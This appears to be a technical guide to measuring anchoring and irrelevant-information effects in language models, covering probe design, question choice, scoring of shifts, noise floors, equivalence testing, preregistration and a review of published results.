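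The position of the probe can also affect the result. As Gibson, Crosse and colleagues (2026) point out in *Same Facts, Different Updates*, earlier research found that models make better use of information at the beginning or end of a long prompt than in the middle. In the bill test, every probe goes between the facts and the question. The restated facts have to come after the original facts, so putting the slot machine somewhere else would mix the effects of its content and its position. To check whether position matters, the tester can move all the probes to the start of the prompt and repeat the test.

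The tester still has to check that each probe is irrelevant to each item. The tester can show the pairs to people who know the subject, ask whether the probe could reasonably raise or lower the answer, and drop any pair for which someone gives a good reason. Some connections are easy to miss. For example, the Canadian Senate has 105 seats, so a slot machine that stops on 53 shows the number of seats needed for a majority. A language model can help find such coincidences, but it shouldn't be the only check, because a model that is prone to using irrelevant information may also produce spurious reasons why it is relevant.

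Assigning probes to items at random also helps, because the few accidental connections that may remain are unlikely to push all the estimates in the same direction.

### Choosing the questions

A test can go wrong before any probes are added if its questions are too easy. A model asked how many days there are in a leap year will answer 366 whatever irrelevant information the prompt contains, and enough questions of this kind will make any model look steady. Jhang screened for known answers in a pilot, and as a result downgraded the planned anchoring tests for three of the six model configurations to descriptive comparisons.

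Invented quantities, such as the length of the made-up river, have the opposite problem, because the model has good reason to use any number in the prompt that isn't described as random.

The most useful factual questions are those a model can answer roughly but not exactly. For example, a model may be able to place a pelican's weight between 1 and 50 kilograms without having a precise figure. An anchor could then shift its estimate, but a large shift would be a clear mistake given what the model can already work out. Because the question has a true answer, the tester can also check whether the anchor made the estimate less accurate.

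The baseline runs help to find such questions. If twenty runs all give 366, there is little uncertainty, so an anchor has little room to shift the answer. If they range from 5 to 12 kilograms, the model's estimate is rough. If they range from 100 to 10,000, it is probably a guess. The spread doesn't show whether the model is right, since it could give the same wrong figure every time. Owusu and colleagues cite earlier work in which confidently wrong models could resist anchors, so choosing questions only because the model gets them wrong could still produce items whose answers hardly move.

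The pilot runs used to choose the questions should not also serve as the baseline. Questions whose answers happened to be unusually scattered in the pilot will tend to produce less scattered answers the next time, with or without a probe.

Huang and colleagues, who wrote the pelican question, wanted questions that had verifiable answers but were unfamiliar to common models. A model generated candidates, and people filtered them and looked up the true values. Unfamiliar questions protect well against memorised answers, but questions that are too unfamiliar bring back the problem of the invented river.

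Forecasts avoid much of this difficulty. The model can't have memorised whether the bill will pass, because that hasn't been decided yet, but it can base an estimate on general information about parliaments. The best items have baselines well away from 0 and 100 per cent, so that the estimate can move in either direction. When the deadline arrives, the tester can also score the accuracy of the forecasts in every condition. Forecast questions expire, though, so the tester has to keep writing new ones. Web search should be off during the test, because otherwise one run may find a news story that another misses.

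### Famous test questions

The classic anchoring questions are poor choices for testing a language model, because its training data probably includes many accounts of the wheel of fortune experiment. A model asked what percentage of United Nations members are African countries, after being shown a 10 or a 65, might recognise the experiment and ignore the anchor. It might also reproduce the human result because that result appears so often in its training data. Neither outcome would show how the model treats an irrelevant number in a new question.

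*Anchors in the Machine* (2025) deals with this by adding other questions and anchor pairs to the famous pair, 10 and 65. The gap between the low and high anchors stays the same, so the effects remain comparable. If a model resisted 10 and 65 but not an unfamiliar pair, recognition would be a likely explanation.

New datasets become familiar too once researchers publish them. Jhang took 36 questions from Huang and colleagues' public set and wrote another 24, which allows a comparison between old and new questions. The slot machine may also be becoming a recognisable sign of an anchoring test, so it's worth using other sources of random numbers, such as a raffle ticket or a die.

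### Fresh and continued conversations

Each run in the bill test starts in a new conversation. Many users instead get an estimate of, say, 60 per cent, add a remark, and ask again in the same conversation, where the model can see its previous answer. The model might repeat the 60 to be consistent, which would hide an effect of the remark, or it might take the second request as a sign that it should change its answer.

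Gibson and colleagues tested the difference with a medical decision about two patients with the same condition. Treatment had an 85 per cent chance of success for Person A and 82.5 per cent for Person B, and successful treatment would give either patient about 20 quality-adjusted life years (years of life weighted by health). The model gave a probability for which patient should be treated first, then answered again with one sentence added about each patient, for example that Person A had no dependents and that Person B was a primary caregiver.

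In the continued version, the model could see its first answer when it gave the second. In the fresh version, it received the patients' details and the new sentences in a separate call, without the earlier answer. Gibson and colleagues compared the two versions on four models (GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5) and eight attributes, including income, age and sex, with 20 runs in each condition.

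Of the 32 differences between the continued and fresh versions, 16 had a 95 per cent confidence interval that excluded zero. Chance alone would typically produce one or two. In 11 of the 16, the added sentences moved more probability to Person B when the model could see its earlier answer. In the other five, they moved more in the fresh version, and four of those came from DeepSeek V4 Flash. So a tester can't assume that continuing the conversation always makes a model more changeable, or always less.

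The continued and fresh versions could give very different results. Mentioning that Person B was a caregiver raised the share of runs in which GPT-5-mini favoured that patient by 81 percentage points in the continued version, but by only 2.5 points in the fresh one. The two figures don't seem to be exactly comparable, because the 81 matches the study's average over four variants of the task, while the fresh version covered only one. But models changed their answers easily in that variant, so the mismatch is unlikely to explain the gap.

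Some people think a patient's dependents should count, so being a caregiver isn't strictly irrelevant, even though the instructions told the model to focus on clinical factors. The study's four placebo controls are closer to the irrelevant probes in the bill test. One gave Person A an even case number and Person B an odd one, and another reversed the two. A third added a statement that there was no additional clinical information, and the fourth repeated the original case word for word.

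None of these controls produced a statistically detectable shift in any of the four models, in either fresh or continued conversations. They may still have had a small effect, but merely asking twice is unlikely to have caused the large shifts after the caregiver sentence. Reversing the case numbers was also a sensible precaution, because a slight bias toward even numbers would have shifted a model's answers in opposite directions in the two versions.

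Gibson and colleagues suggest that the models infer too much from being given new information. If a user repeats a question and adds a sentence, the sentence presumably matters. The placebo results limit this explanation, since the models didn't treat the case numbers as important. They seem to have made the inference only when the new information could plausibly be relevant to the decision.

The effect also depended on how close the decision was. When Person B's chance of success was lower, the added sentences generally influenced the models less, and in exploratory runs with a gap of 5 life years they had no meaningful effect. Three newer models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, showed no shift even in close cases when Gibson and colleagues tried the two most influential attributes. These checks were small and did not repeat the full study.

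Other research suggests that a model treats its own earlier answer differently from the same answer attributed to someone else. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* that models became less overconfident about an answer when the prompt presented it as the user's. The wording of the second request also matters. In *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, asking "Are you sure?" often led Claude to abandon its own price for one the user had suggested, even an implausible one, while ChatGPT revised its price more cautiously.

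For most purposes, fresh conversations should be the main test, because they separate the effect of the probe from the effect of the earlier answer. A tester who also wants to study continued conversations should word the second question exactly like the first, and compare the result with a continued conversation that repeats the question without a probe. If the estimate rises from 60 to 64 both with the slot machine and without it, the slot machine did not cause the change.

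## How to score direction and magnitude across repeated runs

Suppose a model gives the Canadian bill a lower chance than in the earlier examples, averaging 40 per cent over twenty runs of the bare question and 43 per cent over twenty runs that mention a slot machine stopping on 85. In both batches the answers have a standard deviation of 6 points, so roughly two thirds of them fall within 6 points of their average. Twenty runs per condition is realistic, as *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* used the same number when it had five models price a new smartwatch after a low or a high number.

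The *signed shift* is the difference between the averages:

d = mean with the probe − mean at baseline = 43 − 40 = +3 points

Chance alone could easily produce a difference of this size. The standard error of d is the typical gap between the measured shift and the true one. For two batches of n runs each, with standard deviation s, it is s × √(2/n), which here is 6 × √(2/20), or about 1.9 points. If the slot machine had no effect at all, the two averages would differ by 3 points or more about one time in eight.

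### When signed shifts cancel

A single anchor can raise some estimates and lower others, and these opposite shifts cancel when a tester averages them. Suppose the slot machine stops on 50, and the test includes one bill with a baseline of 20 per cent and another with a baseline of 80 per cent. If the estimates move to 23 and 77, the shifts are +3 and −3. Their average is zero, although both estimates moved 3 points towards the anchor.

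The tester can avoid this by counting any movement towards the anchor as positive. That requires knowing which side of the baseline the anchor is on, and working this out from the same baseline runs used to calculate the shift biases the result. Suppose the true baseline is 50, equal to the anchor, and the anchor has no effect. If the baseline batch happens to average 49, the anchor appears to be above the baseline, and the batch run with the anchor, which will probably average about 50, seems to have risen towards it. If the baseline batch averages 51, the anchor batch seems to have fallen towards it. Either way the tester records a pull that doesn't exist, which averages about 1.1 points with 20 runs. Using separate pilot runs to decide the side removes this bias.

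A sentence about rain contains no number for the estimate to move towards. The sentence might raise some estimates and lower others for no evident reason, so the tester has to measure the magnitude of the shifts separately from their direction.

### Magnitude and the noise floor

The *absolute shift*, |d|, ignores the sign, so opposite shifts can't cancel, but neither can noise in the two averages. If the slot machine has no effect, the expected value of |d| is the standard error (1.9 points) times √(2/π) (about 0.8), or about 1.5 points. Averaging over a thousand items doesn't reduce this, because the expected value is 1.5 points for each item. An average absolute shift of 1.5 points could therefore come from a model that the irrelevant remarks don't affect at all.

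This 1.5 is the noise floor, and the identical repeat in the bill test measures it directly. The tester treats the second batch of bare questions as if it contained a probe and calculates the average absolute shift. The batches need to be the same size as those in the real conditions, because larger batches have a lower noise floor.

*BiAxisBias* (2026) reports a comparison of this kind for binary choices instead of numbers. Eight models each made choices about a set of statements, and 17.1 per cent of the choices changed at least once across five wordings with the same meaning. Because five attempts give a choice more chances to change than three, the study also compared three wordings with three identical prompts on a matched set of 320 choices. On average, rewording changed 10.5 per cent of them and repeating the identical prompt changed 6.3 per cent, so more than half of the apparent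 effect of wording occurred even when the wording stayed the same.

It's tempting to subtract the noise floor from the average absolute shift, but the result is too low. If a probe truly moved every estimate by 1 point, up or down, the average absolute shift in the bill test would rise only from 1.5 to about 1.7. Squared shifts are easier to correct, because on average:

(measured shift)² = (true shift)² + (standard error)²

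If the true shifts are 1 point and the standard error is 1.9, the squared measured shifts average 1 + 3.6, or 4.6. Subtracting 3.6, the squared standard error, leaves the true value of 1. This corrected average is also the amount that random shifts add to the Brier score.

Reporting only the magnitude leaves out information that a user needs to correct the estimates. If a probe adds 3 points to every estimate, someone who knows this can subtract 3. If it adds 3 points to half of the estimates and takes 3 from the rest, the absolute shift is the same, but no single correction will help.

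### Showing that an estimate is steady

The 3-point shift in the bill test is not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, but this does not show that the model's estimate held steady. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.8 to +6.8 points, so the data are compatible with no shift and with a shift of 6 points. If the true shift were 3 points, a test with 20 runs per condition would find a significant difference only about one time in three.

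Treating a non-significant result as a pass also favours models whose answers vary more between runs. If the standard deviation were 12 points instead of 6, the same 3-point shift would be even further from significance, and the added noise would make the model look steadier.

An *equivalence test* assumes that the estimate shifts by enough to matter unless the data show otherwise. Before collecting any data, the tester sets a margin, the largest shift they would consider negligible. If the margin is 2 points, the tester checks whether the data rule out both a true shift of +2 or more and a true shift of −2 or less, allowing a 5 per cent chance of error on each check. If the data rule out both, the tester can conclude that the true shift is inside the margin. This is equivalent to checking that the 90 per cent confidence interval lies entirely between −2 and +2.

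Twenty runs per condition can't pass this test. The 90 per cent interval extends about 3.2 points on either side of the measured shift, so it wouldn't fit inside the margin even if the two averages were identical. The number of runs needed per condition is approximately:

n = 2s² × (1.645 + 1.282)² / margin²

The 1.645 corresponds to a 5 per cent error rate, and the 1.282 to 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of passing when the true shift is zero. With s = 6 and a margin of 2, n is about 155, and the model passes only if the measured shift is smaller than about 0.9 points. If the true shift is 1 point, still well inside the margin, an 80 per cent chance of passing takes about 445 runs per condition. Showing that a model is steady takes many runs, which may be why testers often settle for reporting that they found no significant shift.

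The right margin depends on how people will use the estimate. For general forecasting, a margin of 2 percentage points seems reasonable, because random shifts of that size hardly affect the Brier score. It would be too wide for a program that orders further tests for every patient above a 10 per cent risk.

A large enough test can also find a statistically significant shift that is too small to matter. Jhang planned 45 tests of biases in model judgments and fixed a smallest effect of interest before the main data collection. Eleven tests confirmed an effect in the predicted direction, but only one of those effects exceeded its threshold. Comparing effects with a threshold is not quite an equivalence test, because an effect measured below the threshold may truly be above it, but it keeps readers from assuming that all eleven significant effects are important.

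### Percentage points, log-odds and ratios

A shift of 3 points doesn't mean the same thing everywhere on the scale. The *shift in log-odds* takes account of this:

log-odds shift = log(p₁/(1 − p₁)) − log(p₀/(1 − p₀))

Here p₀ is the baseline probability, p₁ is the probability with the probe, and the logarithms are natural. Raising e to the power of the shift gives the likelihood ratio that would have justified that shift.

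Malberg and colleagues use another scale, the *normalised bias score*, in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*. In its most common form it is:

m = k × (a₁ − a₂) / max(a₁, a₂)

The control answer is a₁, the answer to the prompt designed to induce the bias is a₂, and k is +1 or −1, depending on which direction counts as positive. The score always lies between −1 and 1, so it allows comparisons between tests with different answer scales. Three shifts of the same size in percentage points look very different on these measures:

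| Baseline | With the probe | Shift in points | Shift in log-odds | Likelihood ratio implied | Normalised bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 43% | +3 | +0.12 | 1.1 | 0.07 |
| 1% | 4% | +3 | +1.42 | 4.1 | 0.75 |
| 96% | 99% | +3 | +1.42 | 4.1 | 0.03 |

Moves from 1 to 4 per cent and from 99 to 96 per cent are mirror images, so their log-odds shifts are equal in size. The normalised bias score lacks this symmetry. If the tester had asked for the probability that the bill fails, the answers in the bottom row would have been 4 and 1 per cent, and the score's magnitude would have been 0.75 instead of 0.03. This form of the score suits quantities, which have a natural zero, better than probabilities.

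The score also has a more general form that compares how far the two answers lie from chosen reference values:

m = k × (|a₁ − y₁| − |a₂ − y₂|) / max(|a₁ − y₁|, |a₂ − y₂|)

If a tester sets both reference values to the anchor of 85, the baseline of 40 is 45 points away and the shifted estimate of 43 is 42 points away. The score is (45 − 42)/45, or 0.07, the share of the distance to the anchor that the estimate has covered.

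Log-odds cause their own problems near 0 and 100 per cent. The log-odds of exactly 0 are minus infinity, so one such answer would outweigh all the others. In a separate experiment on base rates, Jhang therefore replaces any answer below 0.5 per cent with 0.5, and any above 99.5 with 99.5. The cut-off then partly determines the result. A move from 1 per cent to 0 counts as −0.7 with Jhang's limits, but as −2.3 if the lower limit is 0.1 per cent. Rounding also matters more here. If a model answers only in whole percentages, the smallest increase it can make from 1 per cent is to 2 per cent, a log-odds shift of 0.7, which implies a doubling of the odds. For questions with baselines near the ends, the tester should fix the cut-off in advance and report the shift in both points and log-odds.

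### The anchoring index and selectivity

None of these scores, except the general form of the normalised bias score, takes account of where the anchor was. A shift of 3 points is a weak response to an anchor 45 points away and a strong one to an anchor 4 points away. The anchoring index of Jacowitz and Kahneman makes this adjustment:

AI = (estimate after high anchor − estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

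The 35 from the earlier table is too close to the baseline of 40 to serve as the low anchor. If the slot machine stops on 10 instead and twenty runs average 39, the index is (43 − 39)/(85 − 10), or about 0.05, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from just above 0 to about 0.10. The difference between the two anchored averages is statistically significant, even though neither differs significantly from the baseline. This is because the anchors shift the average in opposite directions, so the difference between them is larger than either one's difference from the baseline, while the standard error is still 1.9 points.

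Dividing by the gap between the anchors also divides the standard error, so an index based on closely spaced anchors can be large by chance. The standard error of the index is about 0.025 with anchors 75 points apart, but it would be 0.19 with anchors 10 points apart.

The index doesn't show whether one anchor moved the estimate more than the other. In this example the estimate moved 3 of the 45 points from the baseline towards the high anchor, or 7 per cent, and 1 of the 30 points towards the low anchor, or 3 per cent. Owusu and Feldman (2026) found that Llama and Qwen models were more susceptible to high anchors than to low ones. If both anchors raised the estimate to 43, the index would be zero even though each anchor shifted the estimate by 3 points. So the tester should report the shift after each anchor as well as the index.

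For quantities, differences are often less informative than ratios. Jhang therefore calculates the index with natural logarithms:

log AI = [ln(estimate after high anchor) − ln(estimate after low anchor)] / [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

For Jacowitz and Kahneman's question about the length of the Mississippi, with anchors of 70 and 2,000 miles and median estimates of 300 and 1,500, the logarithmic index is ln(5)/ln(28.6), or 0.48, while the ordinary index is 0.62. On the ordinary scale, the estimate of 300 miles looks close to the low anchor because it is only 230 miles above it. On the logarithmic scale, it looks farther away because it is more than four times the anchor. Neither index is the correct one, but studies can be meaningfully compared only if they use the same one. The logarithmic index doesn't work for quantities that can be zero or negative, such as a temperature or a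 company's profit.

To put the comparison between a reliable source and a random one into a single number, Jhang calculates *selectivity*:

S = AI for a reliable source − AI for a random source

If an 85 and a 10 from a good forecasting service give an index of 0.50, and the same numbers from a slot machine give 0.05, then S is 0.45. S alone is not enough, because it is zero both for a model that ignores both sources and for one that copies both. An S of 0.45 could also come from indices of 0.95 and 0.50, which would mean the random numbers have a large effect. A higher S is not always better, either. Jhang's supposedly reliable figures were wrong by a factor of 1.5, so ignoring them was reasonable for a model that could already answer correctly. As Jhang points out, S in that test measures how a model responds to the prompt's description of the source, not factual accuracy.

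### When noise looks like bias

Malberg and colleagues tested 20 models for 30 biases, along with a program that picked its answers at random. The program's signed scores were close to zero, as they should be. But its absolute scores averaged 0.54, higher than the average for any of the models, which ranged from 0.32 to 0.41.

Random answers give an average absolute score of about 0.5 even though they have no bias in any direction. The absolute score is 1 minus the ratio of the smaller answer to the larger, and when a₁ and a₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1, that ratio averages one half. The real models' answers were surely less random than this, so their noise floor must be lower than 0.54, but it is hard to know how much lower without scoring pairs of answers to identical control prompts against each other. Until that is done, an average absolute score of 0.35 can't be read as a measure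 of bias.

The same difficulty affects work that builds on the score. In *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026) tested whether a user's biased remark makes a model's later decisions more biased. They compared conversations with no earlier remark, a neutral remark or a biased one, and averaged the absolute values of the scores. With GPT-4o, adding a neutral remark raised the average by 0.019, and replacing it with a biased remark lowered the average by 0.020. Both changes were statistically significant. Without the neutral condition, the test would have shown almost no change, because the two effects nearly cancel.

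It is less clear what those effects are. The average absolute score can rise because bias is stronger or because answers are more scattered, and answers have more opportunity to diverge in a longer conversation. For Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the neutral remark with a biased one lowered the score in 30.6 per cent of cases and raised it in 26.4 per cent, while the average fell by 0.035. So although the average changed little, the score changed in 57 per cent of cases, and some of those changes may be noise.

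### More runs, more items or more wordings

Repeated runs of one item are not independent evidence about other items. Suppose a tester uses 50 items with 20 runs each (1,000 runs per condition), and the true shifts vary between items with a standard deviation of 5 points. Treating all the runs as independent gives a standard error of 0.27 points for the average shift. If the 50 items represent a larger population of questions, the correct standard error is √((25 + 3.6)/50), or 0.76 points, where 25 is the variance between items and 3.6 is the variance that run-to-run noise adds to each item's measured shift. Using the smaller standard error would make many chance results look significant.

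Resampling by item gives the right confidence interval for the average shift without a formula. The tester draws 50 items at random from the 50 in the test, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and includes all the runs for each item drawn. The tester then calculates the average shift and repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95 per cent of the results form the interval. *BiAxisBias* used 20,000 resamples and found that the 4.25-point gap between rewording and repeating had an interval from 0.97 to 7.47. If several items concern the same bill, the tester should draw them as a group, since whatever affects one will probably affect the others.

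For a fixed total number of runs, adding items usually helps more than repeating each item more often. In this example, using 200 items with 5 runs each lowers the standard error from 0.76 to 0.44 without increasing the total. However, the estimated shift on any single item becomes very uncertain, which matters if the tester wants to know which items are vulnerable.

The wording of the prompt also causes error, which extra runs of the same prompt don't reduce. A model's estimate may shift by 3 points after "A slot machine has just stopped on 85" and by 1 point after "The number 85 has just come up on a slot machine". *The Unsampled Truth* (2026), a study of personality-style tests on small language models, calls a change in answers between prompts with the same meaning a prompt artifact, and classes it as measurement error. In *BiAxisBias*, switching between five equivalent wordings changed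 a model's overall score by 5 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model.

Suppose the true shift varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 2 points. Twenty runs of a single wording then leave a standard error of √(4 + 3.6), or 2.8 points, in the estimated average shift across wordings. More runs of that wording could not bring the error below 2 points. Spreading the same twenty runs over five wordings, with matching wordings at baseline, reduces the error to √(4/5 + 3.6), or 2.1 points.

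### Stray answers, refusals and changes in spread

A few odd answers can outweigh the effect under study. If one of the twenty runs with the 85 gives the probability as 0.43 instead of 43 per cent, and the software reads this as 0.43 per cent, the average drops by about 2 points and most of the 3-point shift disappears. The problem is worse for quantities. If nineteen runs put a pelican's weight at 10 kilograms and one answers in grams and is recorded as 10,000 kilograms, the average is about 510 kilograms, though the median is still 10.

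Medians and rules for removing outliers can also hide a real effect. Suppose after the slot machine, 18 runs give 40 per cent and 2 copy the 85. The mean rises to 44.5, but the median stays at 40, and a rule that removes extreme answers would remove the two that show anchoring. It's best to correct obvious unit errors by a rule fixed in advance and report both the mean and the median.

Refusals are a problem because they may be more common in one condition than another. If a model refuses in the runs where it would otherwise have followed the anchor, dropping those runs makes it look steadier. For probabilities, the tester can calculate how much the missing answers could change the average. If 18 of 20 runs average 43 per cent and the other 2 are missing, the complete average must lie between 38.7 per cent, if both missing answers are 0, and 48.7 per cent, if both are 100. That 10-point range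 is larger than the whole shift. Quantities have no upper limit, so this calculation isn't possible for them, and Jhang analyses only the anchoring items that have an answer in every condition. Jhang also allows one retry after an unreadable answer and keeps the first valid attempt.

The refusal rate belongs in the results. The smallest Llama model that Malberg and colleagues tested had surprisingly low bias scores, but it also failed to choose an option in 33 per cent of the tests.

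To detect a change in spread that leaves the average unchanged, the tester can sort each batch from lowest to highest, pair the answers by rank, and average the absolute differences between the pairs. If baseline answers clustered around 40 split evenly into 20s and 60s, the result would be about 15 points. This measure also has a noise floor, since two batches of the same prompt rarely match exactly. To check whether 15 is more than chance, the tester can shuffle all forty answers into two new batches many times and count how often the difference is at least as large.

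### Temperature zero and direct probabilities

A model's *temperature* controls how random its answers are. Setting it to zero switches off the random draw. Malberg et al. and Weerasekara et al. both used this setting, which makes results easier to reproduce and seems to make repeated runs unnecessary.

Running the model at temperature zero hides most of the distribution of answers. Suppose the baseline puts 30 per cent of the probability on "60" and 29 per cent on "65", and the probe reverses these figures. The answer jumps by 5 points even though the distribution has barely changed. In another case, the probe might raise "65" from 10 to 29 per cent and leave "60" at 30, which is a much larger effect, but the answer would still be 60. A harmless rewording could also cause a jump like the first one, and rerunning the identical prompt won't reveal this noise. A tester who uses temperature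 zero therefore needs a noise floor based on equivalent rewordings. Using many items also helps, because accidental jumps in both directions tend to average out of the signed shift, though not out of the absolute shift.

With some models, the tester can read the probability of every possible token. The expected answer is the sum of each possible number multiplied by its probability, so one pass through the model replaces hundreds of runs. *Anchors in the Machine* uses this approach on six open-source models to examine how anchors change the whole distribution of candidate answers. The method works best when the number comes immediately after the question. If the model writes out its reasoning first, the distribution changes with the reasoning, so the tester still has to sample many runs.

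Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, go further and estimate probabilities from a model's internal activity. They train a classifier to sort statements such as "The city of Surat is located in India" into true, false and neither, using only the numbers that the model computes while reading them. A statement P that the classifier labels as true counts as one of the model's beliefs. They then present sentences of the form "Given x, P", where x is another statement that the classifier has not labelled as false, and define *graded belief stability* as:

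γ(P) = (number of statements x for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of statements x)

The threshold t is the lowest probability of "true" among all the statements that count as beliefs. A belief with a γ of 0.88 stays above the threshold alongside 88 per cent of the other statements. Across 12 models, the average γ was typically 0.88 for city locations, 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for medicine uses.

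γ has several gaps as a test of steadiness under irrelevant information. It counts only whether a probability falls to or below the threshold, so a drop from 0.95 to 0.60 may not register while one from 0.51 to 0.49 may. Some of the other statements can be relevant, in which case a lower probability might be correct. γ also applies only to statements the model already classifies as true, which excludes a bill with a 40 per cent chance of passing. Dies and colleagues found that a different way of estimating the conditional probabilities gave similar rankings but quite different values, so a γ of 0.88 has no fixed meaning outside their method.

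They also checked γ against behaviour. They took pairs of beliefs with similar probabilities but different stability, had a simulated user challenge each belief three times, and recorded the probability u of the model's original answer after each challenge:

M = (|u₁ − u₀| + |u₂ − u₁| + |u₃ − u₂|) / 3

The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference was entirely above zero in 11 of the 36, entirely below zero in one, and included zero in the other 24. M is an absolute measure, so it ignores the direction of movement. A model that goes from 0.8 to 0.6, back to 0.8 and then to 0.6 has an M of 0.2, and so does one that falls steadily from 0.8 to 0.2, although only the second has abandoned its answer.

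### How much the tester's choices matter

Testers are free to make these decisions differently, and Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, shows how much their choices can change the result. She ran 2,430 versions of one anchoring test, covering every combination of nine models, three system prompts (background instructions to the model), three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions, and two rules for outliers. Each version had its own anchoring index.

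The indices ranged from strongly negative, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. Vaccaro puts the typical human range at 0.3 to 0.6. A researcher could pick versions that show human-like anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse. They could also choose three models from different companies that happen to agree and present the agreement as a robustness check. Each extra version takes seconds to run and costs pennies, and the researcher need not report in the published paper how many they tried.

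The range overstates the problem somewhat. Among 2,430 independent estimates, the lowest and highest typically lie about 3.5 standard errors from the true value. If every version had a true index of 0.3 and a standard error of 0.1, the lowest and highest estimates would be about −0.05 and 0.65 by chance alone. Some of the remaining variation is real, since the versions include both explicit comparisons and incidental mentions. Vaccaro calls the exercise illustrative and makes no claim about whether anchoring in language models is real.

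Her remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses, methods and analysis before they collect the data. In her template, researchers list the exact version of each model, the full text of every prompt, the number of prompts tried during development, and the rules for handling malformed answers and refusals. For the bill test, they would also have to specify the score, the margin and the number of runs. Preregistration prevents a tester from choosing among 2,430 results after seeing them, but a preregistered test of one version still measures only that version. Extra runs cost so little that a tester can often register a whole set of versions and publish every index.

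## Experiments with irrelevant numbers

Most anchoring experiments on language models ask factual questions, so a model may give a steady answer only because it knows the fact. Anchoring looks much weaker in the newest models than in those of 2024, but part of that improvement may come from their knowing more of the answers.

### Early results

Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o questions with either a higher or a lower number as a hint and compared the answers. The higher hint produced the higher answer in 151 of 162 comparisons. If the hints had no effect, this would be expected in about 81, so there is little doubt that higher hints tended to lead to higher answers.

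The 151 matching signs establish that these models, including the stronger ones, used the figures they saw. They do not show how large the effect was, because a count of signs gives a difference of 1 per cent the same weight as a difference of 50 per cent. The figures were also not clearly irrelevant, since Huang and colleagues describe the hints as facts and expert opinions, which a model may have good reason to follow.

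*Anchors in the Machine*, a single-author preprint, measures the size of the anchoring effect in six small open models, none with more than about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The median difference between estimates after the high and low anchors was 7.17 percentage points. Since the anchors were 55 points apart, that is an anchoring index of about 0.13, compared with 0.36 for the people who watched the wheel of fortune. This comparison is rough because the human figure comes from one question and the models' figure from several. Gemma-2b and falcon-rw-1b showed fairly large shifts, while Llama-2-7b's were widely scattered and sometimes went in the opposite direction to the one anchoring predicts.

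Huang and colleagues tested a wider range of models, from one with half a billion parameters to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Their dataset, SynAnchors, has 60 questions that require a comparison with the anchor and 40 that only mention a slot machine's result. They sampled 100 answers per question in each condition, but only 30 from Qwen3-235B because of cost.

For the comparison questions, they calculated the anchoring index from the median answers after the high and low anchors. They counted a question as anchored if the two sets of answers differed significantly and the index was above 0.4, the lower end of the 0.4 to 0.6 range they give for people. The slot-machine questions had no high and low versions, so they counted a question as anchored if the answers with and without the slot machine differed significantly and the average absolute difference between paired answers was more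 than 20 per cent of the original answer.

| Model | Anchoring index (comparison questions) | Comparison questions anchored | Slot-machine questions anchored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.50 | 50% | 61% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 48% | 68% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.59 | 59% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.46 | 43% | 35% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.61 | 63% | 34% |
| Falcon3-7B | 0.39 | 39% | 45% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39 | 38% | 29% |
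| GPT-4o-mini | 0.48 | 48% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 37% | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B (reasoning) | 0.32 | 33% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.28 | 32% | 15% |

Five of the eleven models had an index below the human range, and the two reasoning models had the lowest. For eight of the eleven, just mentioning a number affected a smaller share of questions than asking for a comparison with it, as Wilson and colleagues' results for people would suggest. The 5 per cent for Qwen3-235B is two questions out of 40, and a significance test at the 5 per cent level might flag that many by chance.

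The slot-machine column probably exaggerates the effect for the smaller models. Huang and colleagues discard the highest and lowest 15 per cent of answers. Suppose the remaining answers have a standard deviation of 20 per cent of their average. Two of them picked at random then differ by about 23 per cent on average, so the question passes the 20 per cent threshold even if the slot machine has no effect. The question must also pass a significance test, but with 70 pairs of answers, a shift of about 7 per cent is enough. A model with erratic answers can therefore have many questions counted as anchored without any large shifts. The test also counts shifts away from the number. It has no neutral version of the sentence, so some of the effect may come from mentioning a slot machine at all.

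Jhang later screened all 60 comparison questions for reuse and found that 19 had no factual answer, because they concerned matters such as personal preferences, bargaining or pay. Some of the shift in answers to those questions may be a sensible response to a hint.

### Confidence and correctness

Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, looked for a way to predict which answers an anchor will move. They tested three Llama models and three Qwen models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each family included a base model (trained only to continue text), a version tuned to follow instructions, and a version trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1.

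The 50 questions came from a collection of anchoring experiments on humans. One states that a slot machine stopped on 64 or on 79, then asks how old Mahatma Gandhi was when he died. Owusu and Feldman fixed nine possible answers to each question, between 64 and 79 for this one, and calculated the probability that the model gave to each, rather than sampling answers. They measured the shift as half the sum of the absolute changes in those nine probabilities, which is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if all the probability moves to other answers.

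In 82.5 per cent of cases, the model's average answer moved towards the anchor. The best predictor of how far the probabilities moved was the model's certainty, defined as the highest probability it gave to any of the nine answers before the slot machine appeared. An increase of one standard deviation in certainty was associated with a shift about 0.04 smaller. Accuracy made no detectable difference after controlling for certainty, so a model that was wrong about Gandhi's age would shift about as much as an equally confident model that was right. The main results held when the analysis was repeated with 99 questions.

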